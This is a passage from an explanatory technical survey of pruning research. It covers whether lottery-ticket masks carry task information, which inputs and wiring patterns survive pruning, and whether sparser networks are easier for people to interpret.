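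In *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization*, Frankle and three colleagues applied SNIP, GraSP, SynFlow and magnitude pruning to untrained image networks, shuffled each mask within its layers and then trained the resulting networks. Accuracy stayed the same or rose. Giving the remaining weights new starting values did not change accuracy. With GraSP, they could also remove the weights it ranked as most important and keep the rest without changing accuracy.

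Shuffling sometimes improved SynFlow's masks. SynFlow tends to remove whole neurons, because a neuron that loses some connections lies on fewer paths, which lowers the scores of its remaining connections. At 96.5% sparsity, it had removed 69% of ResNet-18's channels. Shuffling spread out the surviving weights and reduced the share of removed channels to 3.5%.

Su, Chen and colleagues independently found in *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods* (2020) that SNIP and GraSP masks still work after being shuffled. They also scrambled the pixels of every image and assigned random labels in the data used for pruning. The resulting masks worked as well as the originals when the subnetworks were then trained on real photographs, so the masks' usefulness can't have come from information about what the photographs show.

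They therefore dropped the pruning methods, used a simple formula that favours early layers to set the share of weights to keep in each layer, and picked the weights at random. On CIFAR-10 at 98% sparsity, a ResNet-32 pruned this way reached 89.10% accuracy, compared with 87.94% for SNIP and 89.21% for GraSP.

Both groups tested compression up to about 100-fold and counted surviving connections, including idle ones. Vysogorets and Kempe repeated the test at higher compression and counted only working connections. Between 10-fold and 100-fold, random masks with the same number of weights per layer did as well as the originals on LeNet-300-100 and VGG-19, and better on ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. The results beyond that range were mixed:

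- On LeNet-300-100, the original SNIP and GraSP masks were clearly better from about 100-fold compression, while SynFlow's had no advantage until about 1,000-fold.
- On VGG-19, the original SynFlow masks were better from about 500-fold. SNIP's original and random masks both disconnected the network early.
- On ResNet-18, the random masks still held up well.

This comparison matches the networks by number of working connections, so a difference in accuracy must come from how those connections are arranged. The difference needn't involve the task, because some arrangements may simply be easier to train. SynFlow uses no training data, so its advantage on VGG-19 can't come from information about the images. SNIP and GraSP use labelled examples, so their masks could reflect the task at high compression, but this test alone can't show whether they do.

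Other ways of pruning early do produce masks that depend on exact positions. In *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search*, Arora and Teuscher (2025) argue that SNIP and similar methods fail because they score each weight separately, ignoring how weights interact. Their method jointly adjusts the probability of keeping each weight so that the pruned network's outputs stay close to the dense network's. On ResNet-20 with 1.44% of the weights left, it reached 80.26% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 70.18% for SynFlow. Its masks performed worse when shuffled, though the weights had already trained for seven and a half passes through the data. Arora and Teuscher also list an earlier method, Gem-Miner, whose masks are sensitive to shuffling even though its weights are untrained.

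Both methods search for a mask that works with the weights they are given. The positions they choose could therefore matter because the search has built part of a solution from those weights, as edge-popup does. The same task could require different positions if the weights were different.

### Masks found after training

Frankle and his colleagues also shuffled masks that magnitude pruning had produced from fully trained networks, and here shuffling did reduce accuracy. For ResNet-20, the original masks preserved full accuracy up to 73.8% sparsity, but shuffled masks did so only up to 49%. Masks became sensitive to shuffling early, after about 8% of training for ResNet-20 and about 16% for VGG-16.

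In this experiment, however, the pruned networks continued from their trained weights. A shuffled mask removes many of the large trained weights and keeps small ones, so the drop in accuracy doesn't show that the wiring matters independently of the weights.

Tickets whose weights are reset to their starting values give a cleaner comparison, but the results differ between networks. In Zhou and colleagues' small networks, tickets from iterative magnitude pruning beat random masks that kept the same share of weights in each layer. Su and colleagues pruned VGG-19 and ResNet-32 once after training, reset the weights and found that shuffling the masks did not lower accuracy. Their ResNet-32 tickets were not winning tickets in the strict sense, since at 90% sparsity they reached 92.61% accuracy and the full network reached 94.62%. The VGG-19 tickets came close to the full network, with 93.66% against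 93.70%, and random masks reached 93.77%.

When Su and colleagues instead kept the trained values and restarted only the learning-rate schedule, ResNet-32 at 90% sparsity reached 94.14% accuracy. Shuffling the values among the surviving connections lowered this to 92.38%. They concluded that these networks depend on their architecture, but the shuffle changed only which value each connection had, not the architecture. The test is good evidence that the trained values matter, but it provides little evidence about the wiring by itself.

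The result for early masks therefore can't be assumed to hold for all masks. For masks found after training, positions mattered in some experiments but not in others, and the experiments that found an effect usually also changed the values. A test of wiring alone would compare the original mask with a shuffled version, using new random values for both.

### Tickets relearn the solution they came from

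In *Gradient Flow in Sparse Neural Networks and How Lottery Tickets Win*, Evci, Ioannou and colleagues (2020) studied where a ticket ends up after training. They first tested whether tickets win because they receive stronger training signals than other sparse networks, and found that they do not. They then compared each retrained ticket with its "pruning solution", the trained and pruned network that supplied its mask.

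The experiments used a LeNet-5 pruned to 5% of its weights for MNIST and a ResNet-50 pruned to 20% of its weights for ImageNet. The LeNet-5 tickets restarted training from their initial weights, and the ResNet-50 tickets from their weights early in the original training. For comparison, networks with the same masks were trained from new random weights.

The tickets started closer to the pruning solution and finished much closer. For ResNet-50, the final distance between the two lists of weights was 39.35 for tickets and 215.98 for networks with new values. Evci's group also measured the loss at points along the straight line between each network and the pruning solution,

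θ(t) = (1 − t) × θ₁ + t × θ₂, with t running from 0 to 1.

For tickets, the loss stayed low along the whole line, so the two networks lie in the same basin of the loss. The line from a network with new values crossed a region of high loss.

Finally, they counted how often each network gave a different answer from the pruning solution:

| Network | LeNet-5, MNIST | ResNet-50, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
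| Retrained ticket | 0.9% | 9.4% |
| Same mask, new starting values | 2.8% | 20.3% |
| Another dense network, separately trained and pruned | 2.0% | 16.2% |

Networks that shared the mask disagreed with the pruning solution more often than networks pruned from different starting weights did. Part of the reason is that they were less accurate, with 71.2% on ImageNet compared with about 75.7% for both other groups, and extra mistakes produce extra disagreement. Still, nothing here suggests that sharing a mask makes networks do the task in the same way.

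Winning tickets also tend to make similar mistakes. Averaging the predictions of several networks usually raises accuracy because their mistakes differ. Averaging five ResNet-50 tickets raised accuracy by only 0.54 percentage points, whereas averaging five networks with the same mask but new starting weights raised it by 2.89.

Evci and colleagues also use the basin to explain Zhou's results. Changing the sizes of the starting weights does no harm as long as the ticket stays in the same basin, but larger changes move it out. On this account, a winning ticket preserves the ability to return to one particular solution, which the dense network had to find first.

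This makes it harder to treat a ticket as a self-contained learner that was always inside the dense network. For a similar reason, Martinelli, Brea and Gerstner (2026) call the lottery analogy intuitive but misleading in *The Puzzling Success of Overparameterization*. They object that it suggests one can consider a subnetwork in isolation from the rest of the network.

### Features that start near their final form

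Evci's measurements show that a ticket starts near its solution in weight space, but that distance doesn't explain what the network is close to computing. In *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, Bebchuk and Shavit (2026) ask what a ticket preserves inside the network. They use an artificial setting built from clauses, where they can read the network's features directly and calculate exact distances between them.

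A clause is a small logical condition, such as "x₁ and x₃ are both on". Suppose a neuron learns to detect this condition. Before training, its random weights might already favour x₁ and x₃ slightly, while another neuron's weights favour x₂ and x₅. The first neuron then starts closer to the final feature, though neither detects anything reliably yet.

Bebchuk and Shavit found that winning tickets correspond to locations in feature space that are already near the final ones before training begins. This fits the evidence on signs, since flipping a weight's sign can make an input that excited a neuron inhibit it instead. In *It's not a Lottery, it's a Race*, Pinson (2026) offers a related explanation in which favourable starting conditions lead some neurons to develop larger weights. Magnitude pruning would then tend to keep them.

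The result is precise because researchers know in advance which clauses the toy task contains. Nobody has a complete list of the features that a network needs for photographs, so it remains an open question whether tickets for ordinary image networks also start near their final features.

### From a mask to the task

The experiments support different conclusions about a task, depending on how someone obtained the mask and what happened when they changed it.

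| What an experiment finds | What one can infer about the task |
|---|---|
| Shuffling the mask within layers does no harm | Individual connections reveal nothing about it. The number kept in each layer might, but similar numbers can come from scrambled data. |
| Shuffling does harm, but the method used no data | Nothing specific. The arrangement makes the network easier to train. |
| Shuffling does harm, and the method used data | Possibly something, if the effect remains when both versions receive new starting values. |
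| The mask works on untrained weights | One solution exists that uses those weights. Other weights may need a different mask. |
| The ticket returns to the solution it came from | The mask and its values describe one solution, which other successful networks need not share. |
| In a toy task, tickets start near the final features | The features may be a better thing to compare between networks than the positions of connections. |

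Comparing positions between networks is difficult because hidden neurons are interchangeable. Neuron 12 in one network may have the same function as neuron 85 in another. But each input stands for the same pixel in every network, so wiring at the input layer is most likely to show something about the data. Frankle and his colleagues tested LeNet-300-100 for this reason. Shuffling masks made before training still didn't hurt accuracy except at the highest sparsities, where accuracy was already collapsing, but shuffling masks made by magnitude pruning after training hurt accuracy at much lower sparsities.

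## What the surviving wiring shows about inputs and features

An input with no working connection cannot affect a network's output, so a pruned network that still performs its task does so without that input. This is the most secure conclusion a mask supports, because it follows from the wiring alone and holds for any weight values and any pruning method.

When pruning disconnects an input, it shows that the network can do without that input, which may still carry information about the task. If a network receives the outdoor temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, pruning may cut off either one, although both carry the same information. In Mozer and Smolensky's train task, a network kept one sufficient pair of features and dropped another that would have worked as well.

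An input can also keep connections and still have no effect, as x3 does in the 21-weight example. The number of inputs that have lost every connection is therefore a lower limit on the number that have no effect.

Interpreting the pattern of the remaining connections is riskier, because a pruning method can create a pattern by itself. The best check is to keep the method the same, change the task or the data, and see whether the pattern changes.

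### Inputs that pruned agents do without

In *On Lottery Tickets and Minimal Task Representations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Vischer, Lange and Sprekeler (2021) pruned agents, networks that choose actions in a game or a simulated machine. The agents learned by reinforcement, trying actions and adjusting their weights according to the rewards. Each round of iterative magnitude pruning removed the smallest 20% of the remaining weights across the whole network.

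One task was a maze of 10 by 20 squares, with coins to collect, poisons to avoid and two enemies patrolling gaps in the walls. The agent received six maps of the maze, each marking one kind of object, for a total of 1,200 inputs. Pruning completely disconnected many of these inputs from the first hidden layer. On the enemy map, all the disconnected inputs represented squares that the enemies can never reach.

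Vischer and colleagues found similar gaps in simplified Atari games and in two classic control tasks, and suggested a reason for each:

| Task | What pruning cut off | Why the agent can do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders | enemy bullets more than one step away | only a bullet about to hit requires a reaction |
| Breakout | the ball in the bottom row | the game is already lost |
| Freeway | most positions of the slowest car | the remaining ones leave enough time to react |
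| Cart-Pole (balancing a pole on a cart) | the cart's position and velocity | the laws of motion are the same at any place and steady speed |
| Acrobot (swinging up a two-link pendulum) | the sines and cosines of both angles | building up the two angular velocities is enough |

In simulated walking, about 10% of the weights were enough for full performance, and some inputs had no connections left. The Walker2D agent used 11 of its 22 inputs, and the Ant agent used 22 of its 28.

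Vischer and colleagues tested whether the remaining inputs were enough by training new, otherwise unpruned networks on those inputs alone. In the maze, such a network learned as quickly as one with all 1,200 inputs. Agents also learned Cart-Pole and Acrobot from the two inputs that pruning had left in each. The remaining inputs are therefore sufficient without the rest of the mask or the original weights, though the test doesn't show whether the discarded inputs would also have been sufficient.

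Some of the discarded inputs are uninformative. For example, the enemy map is always zero at a square that no enemy can enter. The weights on that input receive no gradient, so plain gradient descent leaves them at their small starting values while other weights grow, and magnitude pruning then removes them.

The cart's position does matter in principle, because an episode in the standard version of Cart-Pole also ends if the cart runs off its track. An agent without this input presumably succeeds because it balances the pole without drifting too far.

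Another pruned Cart-Pole network, trained with a reinforcement learning method called deep Q-learning, used every input except the cart's velocity and still earned the maximum score. One of those inputs was the cart's position, which Vischer and colleagues' agents did not need. An input can therefore survive pruning even if the task does not require it.

### How the pruning method affects the choice of inputs

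The number of inputs that pruning cut off depended partly on the starting weights. A common scheme makes a layer's starting weights proportional to one over the square root of its number of inputs. A layer with four inputs then starts with weights four times as large as those of a layer with 64, so a rule that removes the smallest weights in the whole network tends to remove a smaller share of the four-input layer's weights.

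In the low-dimensional control tasks, Vischer and colleagues found that pruning reliably isolated the necessary inputs once they divided the input layer's starting weights by ten. Shrinking those weights further made pruning remove too much of the layer. This adjustment can change how many inputs lose their connections, but it doesn't favour one input over another.

They also ran a cleaner test of wiring than the image studies described earlier, because they shuffled the starting values both with the original mask and with one shuffled within each layer. Fully connected agents tolerated much less pruning with the shuffled mask, so the positions of the connections mattered. (In convolutional agents, the starting values mattered more.)

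The positions of the surviving connections probably matter for more than dropping irrelevant inputs. In one version of the maze, Vischer and colleagues multiplied the 1,200 inputs by a random matrix, so that each new input mixed information from all the squares. The mask still accounted for most of the ticket's advantage, even though removing an input no longer removed a single irrelevant square.

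### Why reinforcement learners kept more connections

Vischer and colleagues also trained networks to match an expert network's action probabilities in situations recorded while the expert acted. After the same kind of pruning, these imitators kept their performance at higher sparsities than agents trained by reinforcement learning.

Several reasons have been suggested. A reinforcement learner has to explore, and the situations it learns from change as its behaviour changes. A weight that is small at the end of training may have been useful during exploration. Rewards are also a less direct guide than an expert's choices. The experiments don't separate these possible causes.

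Both kinds of agent played the same games, so the extra connections can't all be necessary for playing well. At least some reflect how the agent learned, which is another reason not to treat the number of surviving connections as a property of the task.

### Local patches in image networks

In an image network, researchers can study how the surviving inputs are arranged as well as which ones survive. Each first-layer neuron of a convolutional network receives only a small patch of the image, by design. Pellegrini and Biroli (2021), in *Sifting out the features by pruning*, asked whether pruning would leave neurons with similar patches in a fully connected network, where every first-layer neuron starts with connections to the whole image.

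The experiment used 1.3 million ImageNet photographs, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. The network had 3,072 inputs, one for each of the three colour values in each pixel, and three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons. Each round of iterative magnitude pruning removed 30% of the remaining weights in each hidden layer. Accuracy rose from less than 9% to more than 12% by the time 99% of the weights were gone. Random guessing among the 1,000 categories would be 0.1% accurate.

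To measure locality, they looked at pairs of pixels connected to the same neuron and counted how often each displacement d occurred:

S(d) = Σⱼ Σ mᵢⱼ mₖⱼ

The inner sum runs over all pairs of pixels i and k whose positions differ by d, the outer sum over the first-layer neurons j, and m is the mask. A neuron connected to pixels at (5, 5), (6, 5) and (5, 7) adds only short displacements, while one connected to (5, 5), (25, 8) and (12, 30) adds only long ones.

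Even a fully connected neuron has more short displacements than long ones, because the image is finite. A 32-by-32 grid has 992 pairs of pixels one step apart horizontally, but only 512 pairs 16 steps apart. Short displacements were much more common in the pruned networks than this effect would produce.

Random pruning to 1% density would leave each first-layer neuron with about 31 inputs, but magnitude pruning left some neurons with far more. Many of these well-connected neurons received input from clear patches or lines of pixels. Their weights often alternated between positive and negative across a line, as in an edge detector. Removing the best-connected neurons reduced accuracy much faster than removing the least-connected ones, so these patterns contributed to the network's accuracy.

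Random pruning shows that sparsity alone doesn't create the patches, but magnitude pruning still might. Pellegrini and Biroli therefore kept the pruning method and changed the task. They used the same photographs each time but grouped the 1,000 categories into ten classes either by meaning, such as dogs and devices, or arbitrarily, by the last digit of each category's number.

With the meaningful classes, the network reached more than 36% accuracy and pruning produced local patches. With the arbitrary classes, it reached at most 13%, compared with 10% for guessing, and the mask looked random. The patches also faded when the network was trained on fewer photographs. So neither magnitude pruning nor the photographs are enough to produce the patches. However, because the network hardly learned the arbitrary classes, the comparison shows that the patches depend on successful learning, but not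 which part of the task requires them.

Two further experiments ruled out simpler causes. When Pellegrini and Biroli rotated the photographs by 20 degrees, the preferred directions of the patterns rotated too, so the pixel grid had not caused them. The researchers also shifted every photograph by a random amount, which removed any bias from objects being near the centre, and patches still appeared. The 2022 conference version of the work, *Neural Network Pruning Denoises the Features and Makes Local Connectivity Emerge*, links the structure to success at the task.

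### Edges and repeated pruning

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar colours, but such correlations between pairs of pixels are not enough to produce the patches. Redman, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *How Iterative Magnitude Pruning Discovers Local Receptive Fields*, trained networks on artificial images that matched the photographs in their average values and in the correlation between every pair of pixels, but had none of the higher-order structure that produces sharp edges. The same pruning procedure found no local patches in these networks.

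The pruning method still affects how localised the surviving connections are. On real photographs, pruning repeatedly produced more sharply localised patches than pruning all at once, and random pruning produced much less local structure than either.

Redman and colleagues explain this as a feedback loop. They measured the kurtosis of each first-layer neuron's total input. Kurtosis is 3 for a bell curve and higher when the total is usually near its average but occasionally extreme. Local features of photographs, such as edges, tend to produce high kurtosis. It rose in almost every round of iterative pruning, and the procedure tended to remove weights whose absence would raise it. In their explanation, the pattern comes from the photographs, and repeated pruning sharpens it.

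### Counting small wiring patterns

Since hidden neurons are interchangeable, researchers can compare the deeper wiring of different networks by counting small patterns, such as two neurons that feed a third. A pattern that appears much more often than in a comparable random network is called a motif.

Zahn and colleagues counted such patterns in 350 networks trained to calculate the forces and torque that a simulated hawkmoth needs for a given movement. The networks had the same design but different random starting weights. After magnitude pruning to 98% sparsity, Zahn and colleagues removed the cut-off connections and compared each network with 1,000 random ones that had the same number of neurons and connections in each layer. The score for a pattern is

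Z = (count in the pruned network − average count in the random networks) / standard deviation in the random networks.

Chains, in which one neuron feeds a second, which feeds a third, were much rarer than in the random networks. Patterns in which connections converge on one neuron or spread out from one were much more common. Average scores were around 10 or more in either direction, and all the networks had broadly similar profiles.

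An uneven distribution of connections across neurons could produce such scores by itself. A neuron with n incoming connections has n(n − 1)/2 converging pairs. Ten connections spread evenly over five neurons make five pairs, but ten into one neuron make 45. The random networks match the total number of connections in each layer but not the number at each neuron, so any pruning method that concentrates connections on a few neurons will produce high scores.

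The number of three-neuron chains also depends only on how many incoming and outgoing connections each neuron has. A neuron with *a* incoming and *b* outgoing connections is in the middle of *a* × *b* chains. If the random networks use the same neurons, a shortage of chains in the pruned network means that neurons with many incoming connections tend to have few outgoing ones. A stricter baseline would keep both numbers the same at every neuron, as Pesce and colleagues did by swapping the ends of connections. The pruned and random networks would then have the same number of converging pairs, diverging pairs and three-neuron chains, and could differ only in larger patterns.

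There is also direct evidence that pruning methods leave their own patterns. In *The Graphon Limit Hypothesis*, Pham, Ta and colleagues (2025) applied random pruning, SNIP, GraSP and SynFlow to untrained networks with hidden layers of 100 to 2,000 neurons. They sorted the neurons by number of connections and measured the connection density in each region of the sorted mask. As the networks became wider, each method approached its own density pattern, which was uniform only for random pruning.

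In the mathematics that Pham and colleagues use, masks that approach the same limit also approach the same frequency for every small wiring pattern, or motif. Pruning methods can therefore produce different motif counts before any training, and SynFlow does so without using any data, so a comparison with random networks can't show that the task caused a motif.

Zahn and colleagues note that they used only one architecture and one pruning scheme, and propose comparing others. Across their 350 networks, the same procedure produced consistent wiring from different starting weights. Linking that wiring to insect flight would require pruning the same architecture in the same way for a different task.

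### Inputs and read-outs in a reservoir

*Node pruning reveals compact and optimal substructures within large networks* studies reservoir computers, randomly connected networks of neurons that usually contain loops. Training adjusts only the output weights and leaves the random weights inside the reservoir fixed.

The main experiments began with 50 neurons. About half received the input signal and, independently, about half were connected to the read-out. Each pruning round temporarily removed a random quarter of the neurons, one at a time, and retrained the read-out each time. It then permanently removed the neuron whose absence gave the lowest error.

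Across five signal-processing tasks, the best pruned networks averaged about 40 neurons or fewer and made smaller errors than the originals. Pruning mostly removed neurons that were disconnected or dead ends. Of the neurons that remained, the share that received input stayed at about half, while the share connected to the read-out rose above half.

Removing neurons at random would leave both shares at about half on average, so the rise must come from choosing which neurons to remove by their effect on error. But the rise appeared in all five tasks, so we can learn little from it about any particular one. A general feature of reservoirs could explain it. Every neuron connected to the read-out has a trainable weight, so removing one reduces the network's ability to fit the signal.

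The lower error is also partly due to selection, because the procedure used the same test data to choose which connections to remove, pick the best network and measure its error. Randomly pruned networks of the same size would be a better baseline than the original networks.

### A physical rule in a pruned network

A wiring pattern is easier to judge when the correct solution is known. In *Interpretable Scaling Behavior in Sparse Subnetwork Representations of Quantum States* (2025), Barton, Carrasquilla and colleagues trained networks to represent the lowest-energy states of two quantum systems. One of these systems, the toric code, has an exact solution.

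The toric code is a grid with a spin of +1 or −1 on every edge. In the state the network has to represent, the four spins around each square must multiply to +1, so an even number of them are −1. Every arrangement that obeys this rule on all squares has the same amplitude (the number whose square gives its relative probability), and all others have an amplitude of zero.

The network receives an arrangement of spins σ and calculates its amplitude as

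ψ(σ) = exp(Σⱼ ReLU(wⱼ · σ)),

where wⱼ lists the weights into hidden neuron j. After magnitude pruning, Barton and colleagues found hidden neurons connected to just the four spins around one square. Three of the weights had one sign and the fourth had the other, all with about the same size W. There are eight such neurons for each square, since the odd weight can be in any of four positions and can be positive or negative.

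If all four spins are +1, each of the four neurons with three positive weights receives 3W − W = 2W. The other four receive −2W and output zero, so the outputs total 8W. If one spin changes to −1, only the neuron whose single negative weight is on that spin has a positive output, 4W.

| Spins around a square | Rule | Total output of the eight neurons |
|---|---|---|
| all four the same | obeyed | 8W |
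| two of each | obeyed | 8W |
| three the same, one different | broken | 4W |

Each broken square therefore divides the amplitude by exp(4W), which is about 55 when W is 1 and about 3,000 when W is 2. As W grows, the network approaches the exact solution, which uses 32 connections per square. The state the network represented changed abruptly when pruning left fewer than about 32 per square.

Barton and colleagues compared this mask with random masks, which failed even with many more connections. Every surviving connection works, including those in the random masks, because the network adds up the outputs of its hidden neurons and has no output weights to prune. Cut-off connections therefore can't explain the failure. The pruned mask performed about as well with new random weights as with the original starting weights.

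Their strongest evidence comes from a network they neither trained nor pruned. They set up the eight-neuron pattern by hand and increased W, and the energy approached the exact value. This confirms that the pattern solves the problem, however one finds it.

The other system, the transverse-field Ising model, is a grid of spins in a magnetic field. Even with the same pruning method, the number of connections at which accuracy collapsed depended on the strength of the field. But in a deep convolutional network, neither the learned mask nor the starting weights made much difference. Barton and colleagues think this is because the network's small filters already restrict each neuron to nearby spins.

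The toric-code masks came from a system of only 18 spins, and the known rule made their wiring much easier to interpret. The eight-neuron pattern is only one way to represent the state, since other researchers had already built exact solutions with different kinds of neural networks.

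## Whether a sparser network is easier to understand

For most tasks, unlike the toric code, nobody knows the solution in advance. The hope is that pruning will reveal it by leaving less to read, and whether that works depends on what it means to understand a network. People call a network interpretable in at least three senses:

- Someone can trace its computation step by step, from the inputs to the output.
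- Its individual neurons stand for concepts that people recognise, such as grass or an opening quotation mark.
- Someone can predict what it will do with an input they haven't tried.

A network can be interpretable in one sense and not in others. Anyone can trace six random weights by hand, although the neurons they connect represent nothing. A researcher may know that a neuron responds to dogs without knowing how it detects them. And anyone who can read digits can predict most of the answers of a digit classifier that is 99% accurate, without looking inside it. The number of connections directly affects only tracing, because each connection adds a step to follow. Researchers have to measure whether it also affects how easily people can tell what neurons represent or predict the network's answers.

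### Tracing a small digit network

A small experiment from 2020 tested how much pruning helps with tracing a network's computation. The network classified MNIST digits using two hidden layers of 32 neurons, which gave it 784 × 32 + 32 × 32 + 32 × 10 = 26,432 weights and an accuracy above 95%. The experimenters used iterative magnitude pruning to cut it to 539 weights, about 2%, and it still got 90.5% of the test digits right. They then drew the whole computation as a graph with a point for each multiplication, addition and ReLU. The graph had 963 points and 1,173 edges, and the experimenters could learn little from it about how the network recognises a digit.

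Most of the edges ran from the pixels to the first hidden layer. A neuron in that layer multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, so the experimenters could replace its edges with a small picture of the weights, showing positive ones in green and negative ones in red. They also drew a separate graph for each of the ten outputs. Some of the pictures showed recognisable shapes, while others looked like scattered dots. The computation after the first layer was still hard to follow.

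With these pictures, pruning the first layer does little to help the reader, because a picture with 784 coloured pixels is no harder to look at than one with 15. The experimenters therefore left that layer whole and pruned only the later two, which they could now cut several times further than before. This version kept 95% of the original weights, scored 93.5%, and had a much clearer graph.

The first layer alone has 25,088 weights, so at most about 150 of the 1,344 later weights can have survived, and a reader has to follow only those one at a time. The clearer network has more than 45 times as many weights as the one that was hard to read, so the total count is a poor guide even to how easily a reader can trace a network. But keeping the first layer whole made it harder to tell what each picture detected, although it was easy to see what happened to the result.

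In the clearer network, the score for the digit 2 was −2.39 for every image. The network answers with the highest-scoring digit, so it answers 2 when the other nine scores are all below −2.39. Keeping one score constant doesn't limit the network's answers, because all ten scores for an image can be shifted by the same amount to give 2 a fixed score without changing which digit scores highest.

Pruning had presumably cut every path from the pixels to the output for 2, leaving it with a bias but no working connections. If so, the network recognises 2s by using the connections to the other nine outputs.

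People who studied the graph noticed that the network mostly worked by ruling digits out. For example, it distinguished a 7 from a 1 partly by checking for ink near the bottom edge. This works because each digit's centre of mass is in the middle of the image in MNIST. A 7 has more ink at the top, so its stem reaches lower than a 1 does. Tracing the connections therefore leads to the prediction that a network relying on this cue should do worse on digits centred in another way.

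The approach failed on a convolutional network. The experimenters cut one to 187 weights, which lowered its accuracy to 80%, but the graph for the digit 7 alone had 1,659 points. Each weight in the first layer is used in 676 multiplications because the filters slide across the image, so a network with few weights can still require a long computation.

### Whether pruning gives neurons clearer concepts

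*Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks* (Frankle and Bau, 2019) considers three ways pruning might affect how easy neurons are to interpret. It might make them easier to interpret by removing unneeded weights that obscure a simpler function. It might make them harder to interpret because a smaller network may have to squeeze its concepts together. Or it might make no difference.

They pruned ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet, by 20% per round and reset the surviving weights to their values from early in training. To interpret the units (channels, in this network), they used a method called network dissection. It runs the network on images in which every pixel has labels for colours, textures, objects and scenes. For each unit, it marks the places where the unit's activation is in its own top 0.5%, and compares this region with the region that has a given label:

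overlap = pixels in both regions / pixels in either region

A unit counts as interpretable if its overlap with some concept exceeds 0.05. This threshold is low, since two regions of equal size pass if they share a tenth of their area (10/(100 + 100 − 10) ≈ 0.053).

Frankle and Bau examined 2,048 units late in the network and repeated the experiment from three random starts. The number of interpretable units stayed about the same until only 16.8% of the weights remained. With further pruning, both that number and accuracy began to fall, and concepts such as objects and scenes were the most likely to disappear.

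After pruning removed 89% of the weights, nearly 80% of the units that had been interpretable in the original network still were, and about 70% of those recognised the same concept as before. This means slightly more than half of the original interpretable units kept their concept. Frankle and Bau concluded that the weights a network can lose without becoming less accurate are also unnecessary for its interpretability, but that removing them doesn't make the network more interpretable. They tested only one network and one way of pruning, and noted that removing whole filters might give a different result.

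In *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability*, von Rad and Seuffert (2024) later tested a different network with a different measure. They pruned GoogLeNet in several ways and scored its units automatically. A unit scores high if the images that strongly activate it look alike, so that an observer could predict which new images will activate it. The correlation between this score and the share of weights pruned was only 0.092.

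Some of von Rad and Seuffert's networks scored highly for interpretability even though their accuracy was 0.1%, the same as guessing among 1,000 classes. They explain that a network that mainly tells colours apart could have very predictable units but be useless at naming objects. Neurons that are easy to interpret are therefore no evidence that anyone understands how a network reaches correct answers.

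*Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* (2025) started from the idea that pruning removes redundant pathways and makes a network rely on fewer, more essential features. It tested a ResNet-18 on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Light to moderate pruning produced more focused heat maps of the pixels behind each answer and kept the network's concepts distinct. Heavy pruning merged unrelated features, which made the network harder to interpret even though its accuracy held up. These results may differ from Frankle and Bau's because this study looked for concepts across a whole layer instead of in single units.

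### Neurons that serve many concepts

One likely reason pruning doesn't make neurons easier to understand is that many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *SPADE* (Soltani Moakhar, Iofinova and colleagues, 2023) mentions a neuron that responds equally strongly to car parts and cats' paws. A common explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons.

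Suppose three inputs report whether a photograph contains a dog, a car or a tree, and the network has to pass this on through two hidden neurons. It can let the dog switch on h₁, the car h₂, and the tree both. The three outputs are then

dog = ReLU(h₁ − h₂)
car = ReLU(h₂ − h₁)
tree = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1)

This gives the right answer whenever exactly one of the three is present. If a dog and a car appear together, both neurons are on and the network wrongly detects a tree, but this mistake matters little if the combination is rare.

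Neither hidden neuron has a single meaning, since h₁ stands for "dog or tree" and h₂ for "car or tree". The network has ten connections, four into the hidden neurons and six out of them. All ten lie on paths from input to output, and removing any of them causes errors. Pruning can't make these neurons clearer, because it only removes connections, and there is no third hidden neuron to represent "tree" separately.

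With three hidden neurons, the network could use a separate neuron for each concept. It would need only six connections, one into and one out of each neuron, and it would handle a dog and a car together correctly. The tangled version uses one fewer neuron but four more connections. A training method that limits connections but allows many neurons should therefore favour the version with one neuron per concept.

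In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) measured how far concepts can mix. They trained a small language model on children's stories, keeping its weights dense but allowing only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each wide layer to be active at a time. When they trained an ordinary dense layer to imitate one of these layers, each neuron in the dense layer mixed about 150 of the original neurons.

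They also checked how easy the original neurons were to understand. A second language model read the passages that activated a neuron most strongly, wrote a description, and used only that description to sort 20 new passages into ones that did and didn't activate the neuron. Across 100 neurons, it sorted 86.6% of the passages correctly, compared with 60.5% for a dense model that predicted text equally well, 66.7% for a dense model of the same width, and 50% expected from guessing. Limiting how many neurons are active can therefore make them easier to understand without removing any connections.

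### Tests on people

Merkle, Weber and colleagues (2023) ran the largest study of how people see pruned networks, *Less Is More*. They pruned the convolutional layers of VGG-16 up to 32-fold and collected online workers' answers to 37,500 tasks. All the tasks used maps showing which parts of a photograph most influenced the network's output.

In one experiment, workers saw heat maps from two versions of the network and judged which was more reasonable, on a scale from −2 to +2. The largest average preference between any two versions was 0.027. Workers also hardly agreed with one another, scoring 0.086 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

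In another experiment, Merkle and colleagues hid all but the most important 10% of each photograph and asked workers which of ten things it showed.

| Compression of the network | Correct answers | "Don't know" or "none of these" |
|---|---|---|
| none | 85.84% | 9.80% |
| 2-fold | 86.40% | 8.96% |
| 4-fold | 82.08% | 12.56% |
| 8-fold | 81.20% | 13.44% |
| 32-fold | 81.32% | 14.20% |

Chance could easily produce the gain of 0.56 percentage points at twofold compression, which Merkle and colleagues see as a sweet spot, because each row is based on only 2,500 answers. The drop at fourfold compression and beyond is too large to dismiss as chance, but some classes became easier to recognise even as the overall score fell. At eightfold compression, workers recognised dogs more often than with the unpruned network (97.2% against 90.0%) and parachutes less often (76.4% against 88.0%).

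These experiments show whether a network relies on parts of the image that people find informative, but they don't test whether anyone can trace the network's computation or predict its answers.

Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) tested prediction in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*. They kept a trained ResNet-50's features and replaced only its final layer, which combines 2,048 features into a score for each class. The new layer used 20 to 30 features per class, and ImageNet accuracy fell only from 74.03% to 72.24%.

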